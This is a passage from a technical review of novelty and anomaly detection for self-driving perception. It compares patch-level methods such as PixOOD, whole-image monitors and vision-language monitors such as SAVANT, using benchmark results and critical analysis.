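This calculation is too pessimistic for a transformer, because the class token isn't an equal average. In each layer, it gathers information from the patches with softmax weights that depend on what the patches show. If each crate patch has an attention score 3 higher than every other patch, its weight is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as large, and the crate's total share rises from 0.15% to 2.9%. If the difference is 5, the share rises to 18%. The patches also exchange information, so those around the crate may encode it too. But the crate isn't guaranteed this extra weight, and DINO's training on crops does little to make the class token describe one small object.

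Keser and colleagues' best monitor missed only 16% of the Lost and Found images, although its feature vector has 768 entries, far too few to describe every part of the street separately. Either the encoder included information about the hazards in that vector, or the monitor responded to something else about those streets.

Smaller patches may also help. With a Gaussian mixture, DINO's ViT-B had an AUROC of 0.87 on Lost and Found with 8-pixel patches and 0.84 with 16-pixel ones. But the evidence is thin, because the smaller ViT-S gained only 0.01 from the same change, and its AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.71 when scored with average similarity instead. Finer patches may not help much if the monitor combines them all into one vector.

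### A score for every patch

The alternative is to give each patch vector its own novelty score. Sixteen very unusual patches then still score as very unusual, however much ordinary street surrounds them. Results on whole images are a poor guide to which score to use. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) adapted image-level methods to pixels and found that the methods that worked best on pixels were not necessarily the best on whole images.

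*Far Away in the Deep Space* uses nearest neighbours, as follows:

1. Run the training images through the encoder and collect the vectors from every location. With 14-pixel patches, Cityscapes would yield about 32 million.
2. Keep 100,000 of them. A greedy procedure picks vectors that represent the rest well, separately for each class, so that the huge number of road patches doesn't crowd out the traffic signs.
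3. For each location $j$ in a new image, find the three stored vectors closest to its vector $t_j$ and average their distances:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\| t_j - r_{(i)} \|$$

4. Arrange the scores in the shape of the image and enlarge the result to full size, which gives a map of novelty.

The usual measure for such maps is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and AP averages it over thresholds that catch a growing share of the anomalous pixels. A perfect map scores 100%, and a map of random numbers scores roughly the share of anomalous pixels in the test, so AP depends heavily on which pixels the test counts.

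On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web images of roads with objects such as animals and unusual vehicles, a small Vision Transformer reached an AP of 79% with these distances and 56% with a score based on the network's own class outputs. A ResNet-50 reached 28% and 29%, respectively. *Far Away in the Deep Space* links the transformer's advantage to its multiple attention heads and reports that vectors from inside the attention step worked better than a layer's output. Both encoders started from ImageNet weights and were then trained to segment street scenes. Because they were not frozen foundation models, the result shows that the method works, but not that DINOv2's features suit it.

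Attention can spread information about the crate across the image, but it can also mix the surrounding road into the crate's own vectors and make them look more familiar. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) classifies each DINOv2 patch vector separately to keep neighbouring patches from influencing the result. This helps only partly, because the vectors come from layer 21 of the encoder, and by then attention has already mixed information between patches many times.

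The search also takes a lot of computation. Comparing an image's 10,658 vectors of 1,024 features with 100,000 stored vectors takes about 1.1 trillion multiplications, while a whole-image search through Cityscapes takes about 3 million.

### How PixOOD models the patches

PixOOD, a method by Vojíř and colleagues, applies this idea to frozen DINOv2 features at a lower cost. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe its steps:

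1. DINOv2 turns each patch into a vector $z$.
2. A small four-layer network, trained on labelled street images, computes a class score $f_c(z)$ for each of the 19 Cityscapes classes.
3. During training, a clustering algorithm condenses the familiar patches of each class into 1,000 typical vectors, called prototypes. For a new patch, PixOOD measures the distance $d(z, k_c^*)$ to the nearest prototype of each class.
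4. The class score and the distance form a pair, $z_c = (f_c(z), d(z, k_c^*))$. PixOOD fits a Gaussian to the pairs of familiar patches in each class and computes the ratio $r(z_c)$ between this density and a reference density for unfamiliar patches.
5. A function $F_c$ converts the ratio into the share of familiar patches of class $c$ whose ratio is no higher. The novelty score is

$$s = 1 - \max_c F_c(r(z_c))$$

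A patch scores as novel only if it would be an unusual example of every known class. For example, a crate patch that ranks in the lowest 0.4% as road, the lowest 3% as wall and below 3% as every other class scores 0.97.

Step 4 avoids the data shortage that affects Gaussians fitted to whole-image features, because a Gaussian over two numbers has only five parameters and there are millions of patches to estimate them from.

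Because step 5 scores patches by rank, about 3% of familiar road patches will also score at least 0.97, unless they fit another class better. A threshold of 0.97 could therefore flag up to about 320 patches in an ordinary image, compared with 16 for the crate. The map is useful only if the crate scores higher than nearly all the unusual patches in a normal street scene.

### Why clustering loses small objects

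*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler method. It takes features from InternImage, a large convolutional network already tuned for segmentation, and uses K-means to divide each image's features into five clusters. A pixel counts as uncertain if its highest class score, before the softmax, is below 1.5. If more than 30% of a cluster's pixels are uncertain, the whole cluster counts as unknown.

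This method got an AP of 50% on RoadAnomaly, where Nayal and colleagues list the dense nearest-neighbour method at 86%. They suggest that familiar and unfamiliar features overlap in complex scenes. Small objects are also likely to be a particular problem, because k-means places its clusters to minimise the total squared distance from patches to their cluster centres. Suppose the road covers 4,000 patches, half in sun and half in shade, with a distance of 0.2 between the two halves. Splitting them reduces the total by $4{,}000 \cdot 0.1^2 = 40$. If the crate's 16 patches lie at a distance of 1 from the road, giving them their own cluster reduces the total by only about 16. The algorithm therefore splits the road and leaves the crate in one of the halves, where it makes up less than 1% of the cluster, far below the 30% limit.

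The larger objects in RoadAnomaly don't have this problem. Nayal and colleagues found that the method kept detecting those for different numbers of clusters.

### Adding words and road layout

Many false alarms in pixel maps fall on trees and sky, which are familiar to the network but vary a lot in appearance. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP's text encoder to suppress these false alarms. The method represents each known class by its name plus 16 learned vectors that act as extra words. Training pulls the segmentation network's feature at each pixel towards the text vector of its correct class and away from the others. A cloud with an odd texture should then still match "sky", while a crate should match no known class well.

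On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a benchmark of small road obstacles, this raised AP to 70%, from 46% for Mask2Anomaly, the method He and colleagues started from. But pixel-level FPR95 worsened from 4.4% to 8.4%. The two measures can diverge because FPR95 depends on the obstacle pixels that are hardest to detect, while AP gives a lot of weight to the easy ones. The map therefore had fewer false alarms among its highest-scoring pixels, but more at the threshold needed to catch nearly all obstacle pixels.

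Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) use the layout of the road in *LARAD*, which adds a branch to a segmentation network to relate each suspicious patch to the patches around it. They report state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks but trail PixOOD on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which they attribute to that benchmark's very small, isolated obstacles. The network's failures include flagging a carriage and some distant mountains because nothing similar appeared in its training scenes.

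| Method | Trained with anomalies? | RoadAnomaly AP | RoadAnomaly FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found AP | Fishyscapes Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on InternImage (Nayal and colleagues) | no | 50% | 62% | – | – |
| Dense nearest neighbours, as Nayal and colleagues list it | no | 86% | 10% | – | – |
| Text alignment (He and colleagues) | yes | 79% | 13% | 70% | 8.4% |
| Road layout (Mu and colleagues) | yes | 94% | 4.0% | 78% | 12% |
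| PixOOD, as Mu and colleagues list it | no | 96% | 4.3% | 94% | 0.5% |

PixOOD detects small obstacles remarkably well for a method that never trained on an anomaly. Its results are good evidence that frozen DINOv2 patch features, combined with a little training on street classes, can reveal a small unknown object. The method is less reliable when the surroundings change as well. Mu and colleagues list PixOOD's AP as 69% and its FPR95 as 54% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, whose pictures come from many kinds of places.

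### 87% on the road, under 1% on the full frame

Benchmarks such as Lost and Found usually score only the road region, masking out pixels on buildings, trees and sky with an "ignore" label. De Martino and colleagues evaluated PixOOD with and without this mask on the 1,203 test images of Lost and Found, using the smallest version of each encoder.

| Encoder | AP, road only | FPR95, road only | AP, full frame | FPR95, full frame |
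|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.46% | 1.81% | 0.20% | 70.49% |
| DINOv3 | 78.86% | 14.61% | 0.31% | 62.11% |

Both sets of figures can be true of the same map. An image might have 500,000 road pixels and a crate of 3,136 pixels, with half of the crate's pixels above the threshold. If 100 road pixels also exceed it, 94% of the flagged pixels in the road area belong to the crate. The rest of the frame has about 1.6 million pixels. If half of them exceed the threshold too, precision over the whole frame falls to 0.2%. Even if only 1% of them did, precision would be 9%, because the crate is so small relative to the frame.

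De Martino and colleagues attribute the collapse entirely to false alarms off the road, but its size is still surprising. If both tests count the same obstacle pixels, the threshold that catches 95% of them is the same, so the false alarm rate on the road is still 1.81%. To reach 70% overall, about 93% of the off-road area would have to exceed the threshold, even if that area made up three quarters of the frame. PixOOD was trained on buildings, vegetation and sky, so it should score most of them as familiar. In the railway test described below, which also scores the full frame, FPR95 was about 30% at the highest resolution. The exact figure for Lost and Found may therefore reflect something particular to these models or to how the test treats the formerly ignored pixels. The basic point doesn't depend on that figure, because even a 1% false alarm rate would produce far more false alarm pixels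 than the crate occupies.

A vehicle that uses such a map therefore needs to know where the road is. People marked the road by hand in the benchmark, but a vehicle on the street would have to get the road mask from its perception network, a stored map or another sensor. Using the perception network is risky because if it labels the crate as "wall", the mask will exclude the crate from the search. Filling the holes in the mask would solve this for a crate in the middle of the lane, but not for one at the edge. Restricting the search to the vehicle's planned path might be safer. Either way, the vehicle would get no early warning of things that have not reached the road yet, such as a cow on the verge.

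### DINOv3, image size and speed

DINOv3 did worse than DINOv2 on the road. De Martino and colleagues think this is probably because its patches are 16 pixels wide instead of 14, so a 2,048 by 1,024 image has 8,192 patches instead of 10,658.

Their railway results suggest that the number of patches is not the only factor. They retrained both versions of PixOOD on railway scenes and tested them on 1,800 images with obstacles added by computer. At the highest resolution, with the longer side at 1,792 pixels, DINOv3 was better, with an AP of 57% compared with 44% for DINOv2. At 896 pixels, DINOv3 fell to 25%, although it still had about 2,000 patches. DINOv2 reached 40% at 640 pixels with only about 1,300 patches. Since DINOv3 did worse here despite having more patches, something else about its features, or about how they behave in small images, must contribute.

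De Martino and colleagues also made PixOOD much faster. Most of the time had gone into the scoring in steps 4 and 5, which ran on the ordinary processor, one class at a time. Each pair $z_c$ has only two coordinates, so they computed the final score in advance on a 200-by-200 grid for each class and looked it up on the graphics processor. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots, a version with this scoring took 62 milliseconds per image at 640 pixels, down from 235. Compiling the whole program for the hardware reduced the time to 13 milliseconds. Moving the scoring to the graphics processor changed AP by less than 0.15%.

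| Encoder | Longer side of image | Images per second, desktop RTX 4060 | Images per second, Jetson AGX Orin | AP on railway images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 640 pixels | 182 | 75 | 40% |
| DINOv2 | 896 pixels | 80 | 36 | 47% |
| DINOv3 | 640 pixels | 107 | 46 | 11% |
| DINOv3 | 896 pixels | 38 | 20 | 25% |

(DINOv2 ran in half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits. DINOv3 was numerically unstable in that format and needed 32 bits, which accounts for much of its slower speed. The times exclude loading and normalising the image.)

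All but one of these configurations exceed the target of 25 images per second. However, the 87% on Lost and Found comes from images 2,048 pixels wide, more than twice as wide as any in the speed test. At 640 pixels, the 56-pixel crate would be only 17.5 pixels wide, little more than one patch. At full size, DINOv2 would process fewer than 10 images per second on the Orin if the time grows only in proportion to the number of patches. The study therefore shows that PixOOD can detect small road hazards accurately and that it can run fast, but not that it can do both at once.

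### One flag or a map?

Keser and colleagues flag whole images rather than produce pixel maps, for several reasons. They argue that pixel maps raise too many false alarms, and illustrate this with Mask2Anomaly on night, rain and hazard images. Avoiding every false alarm among millions of pixels requires far more accuracy than making one decision per image. If one part of an image is unfamiliar, other parts probably are too, so the system should reprocess the whole image. Pixel methods also usually need supervision and get worse outside the scenes they were trained on, so they need a second system to determine when to trust them.

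The false alarms are real, though De Martino and colleagues' full-frame results support the complaint more strongly than Keser and colleagues' own pictures do, and He and colleagues started from the same problem. The argument about millions of pixels can also be made precise. If a system flags an image whenever any patch exceeds the threshold, and patches raise false alarms independently, then keeping flags to at most 5% of familiar images means that only about one patch in 200,000 can raise a false alarm.

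But that argument applies only to one crude way of using the map. Real false alarms are not independent, and many are isolated patches or thin strips along the outlines of objects. A system could require several neighbouring patches on the road to exceed the threshold, which a crate covering 16 patches would satisfy and most stray patches would not. It could then set the threshold so that it flags 5% of familiar images, the same rate used for a whole-image monitor. Testing would be needed to find out how many hazards it would miss at that setting. A direct test would turn PixOOD's map into one number per image and compare it with Keser and colleagues' monitors on the same images, but neither group ran it.

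The claim that novelty in one place implies novelty elsewhere is plausible for fog or a street in another country, but it doesn't fit Lost and Found, where only a single object is out of place. The objection about supervision applies to Mask2Anomaly but not to PixOOD or dense nearest neighbours, which need street labels but no anomalies. Keser and colleagues' argument is stronger for unfamiliar surroundings, as PixOOD's weak result on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track suggests.

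A more basic limitation of a whole-image flag is that it doesn't locate the hazard. A crate in the lane and a crate on the pavement could produce the same score, although only the first calls for braking. A map of scores across the image would show where the hazard is and let engineers check what the monitor responds to. If Lost and Found images score highly and the map's high values fall on the crate, the detection is genuine, but if they fall on the bonnet or the sky, the monitor has probably learned to recognise the dataset.

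### Using both

Keser and colleagues describe the two kinds of detection as complementary and suggest combining them in future work. The simplest way is to add their scores, and He and colleagues tested a version of this. Their final score weights the segmentation network's confidence at 0.7, the match between pixel and text at 0.2, and the match between CLIP's vector for the whole image and each class name at 0.1. Adding the whole-image match lowered FPR95 from 9.2% to 8.4% but left AP about the same (69.7% to 69.5%), and it slowed the system from 7.9 to 6.7 images per second.

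The small gain is not surprising. For any given class, the whole-image match is the same number at every pixel, so it can't distinguish the crate from the asphalt beside it unless the two resemble different classes. It can only make the system more or less likely to accept a class across the entire image. The weights were also set by hand using several datasets, so even this small improvement is uncertain.

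Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but small objects would often go undetected because the whole-image score is likely to miss them. Accepting an alarm from either detector would catch more crates but raise more false alarms. If the detectors were independent and each flagged 5% of familiar images, together they would flag almost 10%.

The whole-image score and the patch map should probably have different uses. The whole-image score would measure whether the surroundings resemble the reference set. On a dry street at noon they do, so the patch map is likely to be reliable and the vehicle can use it to search the road for a crate. In thick fog the map may flag every region, and the vehicle would treat the whole scene as unfamiliar instead of looking for individual objects. A high whole-image score shouldn't turn the map off, though, because an overturned lorry that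 fills a third of the frame would also raise the score. The vehicle would still need the map to find which part of the road is blocked.

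## What if every object is familiar but the combination is not?

A patch map would probably not flag a truck carrying traffic lights. The patches on the truck resemble truck patches in the reference set, and those on the lights resemble patches from junctions. If every patch has a close match, every patch gets a low novelty score, and the map doesn't show that the lights are moving with the traffic. The same goes for a stop sign on a billboard. Both kinds of scene have already misled real cars. Elhafsi and colleagues point out that driving datasets such as BDD100K label traffic lights without separating working ones from ones a driver should ignore, so training on them doesn't teach a detector the difference.

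### What the features would have to encode

Suppose a feature vector had two entries, one for trucks and one for traffic lights. A truck waiting at traffic lights would get $(1, 1)$, and so would a truck carrying traffic lights along a motorway. The reference set contains many trucks waiting at traffic lights, so the second scene would be at distance zero from a familiar one.

*Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) states this as a general result. Let $\phi$ be the encoder and $\psi$ any rule that turns features into a verdict. If $x$ is normal, $x'$ is anomalous and $\phi(x) = \phi(x')$, then $\psi(\phi(x)) = \psi(\phi(x'))$, so the verdict is wrong for one of them. The proof requires identical vectors, which real encoders almost never produce. Mishra and colleagues also apply the conclusion to vectors that are merely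 close, but a score can sometimes separate those, as with the image pairs that CLIP embeds alike.

A third entry for "light carried by a vehicle" would fix the toy example, since the two scenes would then be $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$. In a real encoder, the change also has to be large enough to detect. If an ordinary street's vector differs from that of its nearest reference image by 0.5, and the odd arrangement shifts it by 0.1 perpendicular to that difference, the distance rises only from 0.50 to $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.01} \approx 0.51$.

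Some combinations are easier to detect. If the first entry stands for a runner and the second for a motorway, runners on tracks get $(1, 0)$ and ordinary motorways get $(0, 1)$. A runner on a motorway gets $(1, 1)$, which is far from both, so nearest neighbours would detect it without an entry for the relation between the runner and the motorway. The truck is harder because trucks and traffic lights often appear in the same picture, and only their arrangement is new.

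Mishra and colleagues trained detectors on synthetic images and tested them on 1,026 real photographs of everyday subjects in fitting or unfitting surroundings. CLIP's AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance. Their own method reached 0.80. It adds small trained modules to a frozen CLIP to get separate vectors for the subject, the surroundings and the whole scene. It learned from labelled anomalies in the same 15 categories, which a novelty monitor would not have. Still, the result suggests that CLIP's layers carry usable information about the combination even when its final vector barely reflects it.

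### Comparing patches and objects in simulated scenes

Most driving tests of this problem use scenes that Elhafsi and colleagues built in CARLA, a driving simulator. Sixteen scenes show a stop sign pictured on a billboard or poster, 18 show a truck carrying a traffic light, and 15 show a strange object, such as an elephant, a boat or an airplane, in the next lane. Another 20 show ordinary stop signs and traffic lights. All the odd scenes made the simulated car stop somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of a junction or on a motorway.

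Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, used scenes from this collection to test DINOv2. Their encoder divides each image into 256 patches and gives each one a vector of 384 numbers. They compared two versions of the monitor:

- The patch version compares each patch with the closest one in the reference set, much like the nearest-neighbour maps for small objects. (The published formula keeps only the best match in the whole image, which would let one familiar patch of sky make everything look familiar, but the heat maps show a separate score for each patch.)
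- The object version first uses a detector, OWLv2, to draw boxes around objects and a segmentation model, SAM2, to outline them. It then averages the patch vectors inside each outline and scores the average.

The threshold was set by scoring each reference image only against images from other drives. Consecutive frames from one drive look so alike that including them would have made the threshold too low. A filter then deleted small isolated regions from the map of flagged areas.

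The table gives the share of anomalies detected and then the false alarm rate. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images, received each picture with a prompt asking about each object in turn.

| Scenes | GPT-4o | Patches, filtered | Objects, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light on a truck | 0.30 / 0.06 | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.33 | 0.17 / 0.11 |
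| Strange objects | 0.62 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.37 / 0.18 |
| All scenes | 0.33 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.17 |

Ronecker and colleagues call the object version comparable to GPT-4o because its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of anomalies detected, was 0.51 against GPT-4o's 0.47. But the object version missed more than half of the anomalies and raised a false alarm on about one in six normal frames.

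The scoring may have been stricter for the DINOv2 monitors than for GPT-4o. Filtering only removes flagged regions, so it can't flag new frames, yet it raised the object version's detection rate from 0.37 to 0.44. This is probably because a detection counted only if the flagged area overlapped the true anomaly well enough, and filtering removed stray regions that had reduced the overlap. GPT-4o doesn't outline regions, so it can't have faced that requirement.

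The best result was on trucks, but it is also the least convincing because the truck in some of these scenes was a Tesla Cybertruck, which never appears in the reference set. In at least one example, the patch version flagged only the Cybertruck and ignored the light, so it detected an unfamiliar object rather than an unusual combination. The billboards are a cleaner test, and the object version detected 17% of them at a false alarm rate of 11%. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that the patch version responds mainly to visual novelty, and that looking at embeddings in isolation may lose the context that makes a combination odd. Averaging within an outline describes the light and the truck more cleanly, but it doesn't describe one being on the other unless a single outline covers both or attention has already mixed that information into the patches.

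### A whole-image vector on familiar and unfamiliar routes

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) used CLIP's vector for the whole image to compare each frame of the CARLA scenes with the five most similar reference images. This method detected 86% of the anomalous frames with a false alarm rate of 5%, which looks much better than any result in the table.

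However, the reference set included normal frames from the same simulated routes, so the anomaly was often the main difference. When Sinha and colleagues built the reference set only from routes that never passed an anomaly, the false alarm rate rose to 57% and the detection rate to 99%. CLIP's vector changes when a truck with lights drives into a known street, but it changes about as much when the street is new. A shuttle bus on a fixed route might therefore get close to the first result, but a car that goes anywhere would have the higher false alarm rate.

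### Putting the scene into words

A description such as "car on the road, building by the road, traffic light on a truck" leaves out nearly everything that made the new routes look novel to CLIP. It also turns the odd arrangement into a phrase that ordinary descriptions don't contain. Elhafsi and colleagues started this line of work with the following procedure, run twice a second:

1. OWL-ViT, an object detector that accepts any text label, checks the image against a list of objects combined with phrases such as "near the road" or "on a billboard".
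2. A program inserts the detected labels into a prompt with worked examples.
3. A language model, text-davinci-003, answers four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the vehicle, whether the vehicle can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
4. The model then classifies the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

The language monitor detected 92% of the anomalies, with a false alarm rate of 22%. The Mahalanobis distance on an object detector's features detected 48% at a similar false alarm rate. On drives past ordinary traffic lights, though, the language monitor raised a false alarm on 46% of observations.

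The 92% detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a detection. False alarms were counted per observation. In the anomalous drives, the monitor raised them on 12% of the observations made when the anomaly was out of view. If an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, or ten observations, independent random alarms at that rate would count as a detection $1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 72\%$ of the time.

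Many of the errors came from the descriptions. OWL-ViT labelled real stop signs as pictures on nonexistent billboards, possibly because lighting in the simulator made the background look flat. When Elhafsi and colleagues supplied true descriptions from the simulator, detection rose to 100% and false alarms fell to 8%. This is good evidence that the language model could judge these scenes given correct descriptions. The model was still sometimes unreliable. It flagged "a building by the road" as a hazard in one scene but not in others, and accepted a stop sign on a billboard because a vehicle should be able to obey stop signs. Changing the order of the objects in the prompt reversed both verdicts.

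The method also misses most errors in the list of objects it is given. If the car's object detector leaves the traffic light out of the list, for example, the remaining description is of an ordinary truck. In a separate test, the language monitor flagged only 9% of the cases in which the detector had made a mistake, while SCOD, a measure of the detector's uncertainty, flagged 80% at about the same rate of false alarms.

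### Measuring distance between descriptions

A program can also turn the description into a feature vector, called an embedding, and compare it with the embeddings of descriptions of familiar scenes. Sinha and colleagues did this with two language models. With Mistral, which has about 7 billion parameters, the monitor detected 95% of the anomalous frames with a 5% false alarm rate. With MPNet, which has 110 million parameters, it detected 69% at the same false alarm rate. GPT-4, prompted to classify frames directly, detected 74% with a 19% false alarm rate.

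This comparison gives the embeddings an advantage, because they received true descriptions from the simulator, while GPT-4 seems to have received descriptions from OWL-ViT. But a change of route did not affect the descriptions, which is important because CLIP failed when the route changed. In tests on purely written scenes, accuracy also depended more on how many kinds of familiar thing the reference set covered than on its size, so ten thousand descriptions of the same few streets would add little.

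### A fast check and a slower judgement

An embedding only shows that a description is unusual, so Sinha and colleagues pair it with a slower language model that runs only after the faster embedding check raises an alarm. This model reasons in text about whether the anomaly matters and, if it does, chooses among prepared fallback manoeuvres. While it runs, a planner keeps those manoeuvres possible, usually by slowing the car.

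In a demonstration of the full design, a drone came across an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground. The fast check raised an alarm, and the language model correctly decided that the drone could land anyway. When another drone occupied the landing spot, the system chose a different one. In 500 simulated flights, the drone reached the fallback chosen by the language model every time, compared with 23% of the time for a planner that did not account for the model's delay.

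In written scenes about an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. The driving scenes did not test this distinction, because every anomaly in them needed a response. The slower model also never receives a scene that the fast check accepts, so it cannot catch dangers that the fast check misses. If the fast check caught 69% of dangerous scenes and the slower model classified 89% of those correctly, the pair would respond to only 61% of dangerous scenes.

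The simulated flights assumed the model would answer within 1.5 seconds. On the real hardware, GPT-4's reasoning took 18.9 seconds on average, including the connection to a remote server. The drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, which took 3.1 seconds.

### SAVANT and other vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts an image and a question and answers in text, so it doesn't need a separate detector to list the objects. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, propose a procedure called SAVANT that makes such a model describe the scene before judging it. Four queries ask about four layers:

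- the street, including its surface and markings
- infrastructure such as signs and signals
- movable objects
- weather, light and visibility

A fifth query gives the model the image and all four descriptions and asks whether anything is inconsistent. In the truck example, the description of the movable objects should mention the truck's load, which the model can then compare with the description of the signals.

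On real driving images, Gemini 2.0 Flash detected 62% of anomalies when prompted directly and 90% with SAVANT and automatically tuned prompts. Its accuracy rose from 73% to 88%. Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters improved less, from 55% accuracy when prompted directly to 60% with the full tuned procedure.

Brusnicki and colleagues then trained that small model on labelled images to answer in one step. It reached 94% accuracy on a balanced test set of 1,020 images, detecting 91% of anomalies with about 3% false alarms, and took 0.08 seconds, compared with 17.8 for Gemini's five queries. This is the best result on real images for any method in this section, but Gemini wrote the first version of the labels, which two people then corrected, so the test may favour models that label scenes as Gemini does. The training and test images also come from the same collection, CODA, which gathers many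 kinds of unusual driving scenes. The test images were drawn from a larger set in which about 44% of the anomalies involve the street layer and 18% the environment, so the score doesn't show how often the model would catch a truck with traffic lights.

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead sped up a 7-billion-parameter model by storing most of its weights in 4 bits and using a faster implementation of attention. This cut the time per answer from about 25 seconds to 0.5 seconds on a desktop graphics card. The choice of compression format was critical. With one 4-bit format, the model did reasonably well on still images but detected only 10.6% of anomalies in video. They tested the model on road damage and traffic hazards, not on unusual combinations of familiar objects.

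| Method | Time per answer | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector and MPNet embedding (Sinha and colleagues) | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| Small model trained with SAVANT's labels (Brusnicki and colleagues) | 0.08 s | 1.1 m |
| Object detector and Mistral embedding (Sinha and colleagues) | 0.35 s | 4.8 m |
| Compressed 7-billion-parameter model (Runwal and colleagues) | 0.5 s | 7 m |
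| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning in text (Sinha and colleagues) | 3.1 s | 43 m |
| SAVANT with five queries to Gemini (Brusnicki and colleagues) | 17.8 s | 247 m |
| GPT-4, reasoning in text (Sinha and colleagues) | 18.9 s | 263 m |

The hardware differs between rows, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones listed, so only the large gaps mean much. SAVANT's first four queries don't depend on one another, so running them in parallel would make it considerably faster.

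### Checking the stated operating conditions

Language can also express rules that a reference set can't. If a manufacturer decides that its car must not drive on roads without lane markings, an engineer can add that condition to a prompt without collecting images or retraining a model. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can recognise such conditions without task-specific training. They collected ten images for each of 232 elements, including signs, road markings, scenery and weather.

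GPT-4o named the right element in 40% of images when given one long list of all the elements. Splitting the list among five "expert" roles, each with its own prompt, raised accuracy to 59%, and adding instructions to reason step by step raised it to 73%. That version needs more than 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of prompt text and five copies of the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well with the same prompts.

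Each image counted towards only one element, so this test couldn't measure false alarms. On Mapillary Vistas, where the elements were fewer and more common, GPT-4o found 92% of them, but 18% of its reports were wrong. Ünal and colleagues judge 73% too low for use on board because a missed violation could let the system run in unsafe conditions. They recommend the method for checking routes in advance.

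A procedure that describes a scene before judging it risks carrying errors from the description into the judgment. When GPT-4o first had to name the type of road and then choose only from elements expected there, its success rate fell to 22%, because an early mistake ruled out the right answer. SAVANT reduces this risk by supplying the image again in its last query.

### A reason or a distance

Text output is useful mainly because people can read it. When GPT-4o flagged one of Ronecker and colleagues' trucks, it gave the vehicle's misalignment as the reason and treated the traffic lights as normal. An engineer who reads that explanation can tell that the alarm was right by luck, which a novelty score of 0.8 would not have shown. SAVANT's small trained model, the fastest vision-language monitor, loses much of this advantage because it outputs only two tokens.

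General knowledge should also help to separate harmless oddities from dangerous ones. Two new billboards, one showing a hamburger and the other a stop sign, might be equally far from the reference set, even though only the second could make the car brake. But whether a billboard is dangerous depends on the car's software, which general knowledge doesn't cover. GPT-4o accepted one stop-sign billboard as "an important safety reminder". That is a reasonable reading for a human driver, but not for a car that stops at every stop sign it detects.

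One answer is to judge what the car does. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model a video that stops before the outcome and have it predict what the car should do. A fixed rule then compares this prediction with what the car did. Braking for the truck's lights would count as an anomaly, but following it at a steady speed would not. On 235 computer-generated clips, this method detected 77% of inappropriate actions, compared with 54% for a model that judged the video in one step, but its false alarm rate was 12% rather than 7%. The method doesn't need to decide whether the scene is unusual, but it can detect an inappropriate action only after the car has begun it.

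## Does an unfamiliar scene mean that the driving system will fail?

A driving system can cope with a scene unlike its training data and fail in one that closely resembles it. That gives four cases:

| | The system copes | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | On a dry street at noon, it labels the road and the cars correctly. | It misses a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. |
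| Unfamiliar scene | In light fog, it still detects every car. | It labels a crate in the lane as road. |

Even a perfect novelty monitor separates only the rows, so it would raise a needless alarm in the fog and none for the pedestrian.

A better encoder would not enable a novelty monitor to predict a network's errors. Suppose that two networks learn from the same training images, and that in the same fog one detects every car while the other misses a car. The monitor computes its score from the image and the reference set, so it gives the same verdict for both networks, and as a prediction of failure that verdict must be wrong for one of them. An image-only monitor could in principle learn to predict one network's errors, because a fixed network always makes the same error on the same image. But it would need training on a record of those errors, which a novelty monitor does not have.

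### Discarding the least familiar images

Novelty could still be a useful warning if unfamiliar images tend to produce more errors. Keser and colleagues tested this with three versions of the segmentation network DeepLabV3+, all trained on Cityscapes and run on the Indian Driving Dataset. They used their best monitor, Grounding DINO's SwinB with a flow, to rank the Indian images by how close they were to Cityscapes. They then measured segmentation quality on all the Indian images and on the closest 75%, 50% and 25%.

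The table gives mean intersection over union (IoU) and then mean accuracy, in per cent. Mean accuracy is the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over the classes. Mean IoU also counts pixels that the network wrongly assigns to a class. It divides the correctly labelled pixels in each class by all pixels that belong to the class or that the network assigned to it, then averages the results over the classes.

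| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 / 62.84 | 45.85 / 65.10 | 34.22 / 52.25 |
| Closest 75% | 44.73 / 63.62 | 46.81 / 65.81 | 35.40 / 53.32 |
| Closest 50% | 46.86 / 64.82 | 48.35 / 66.54 | 36.59 / 54.11 |
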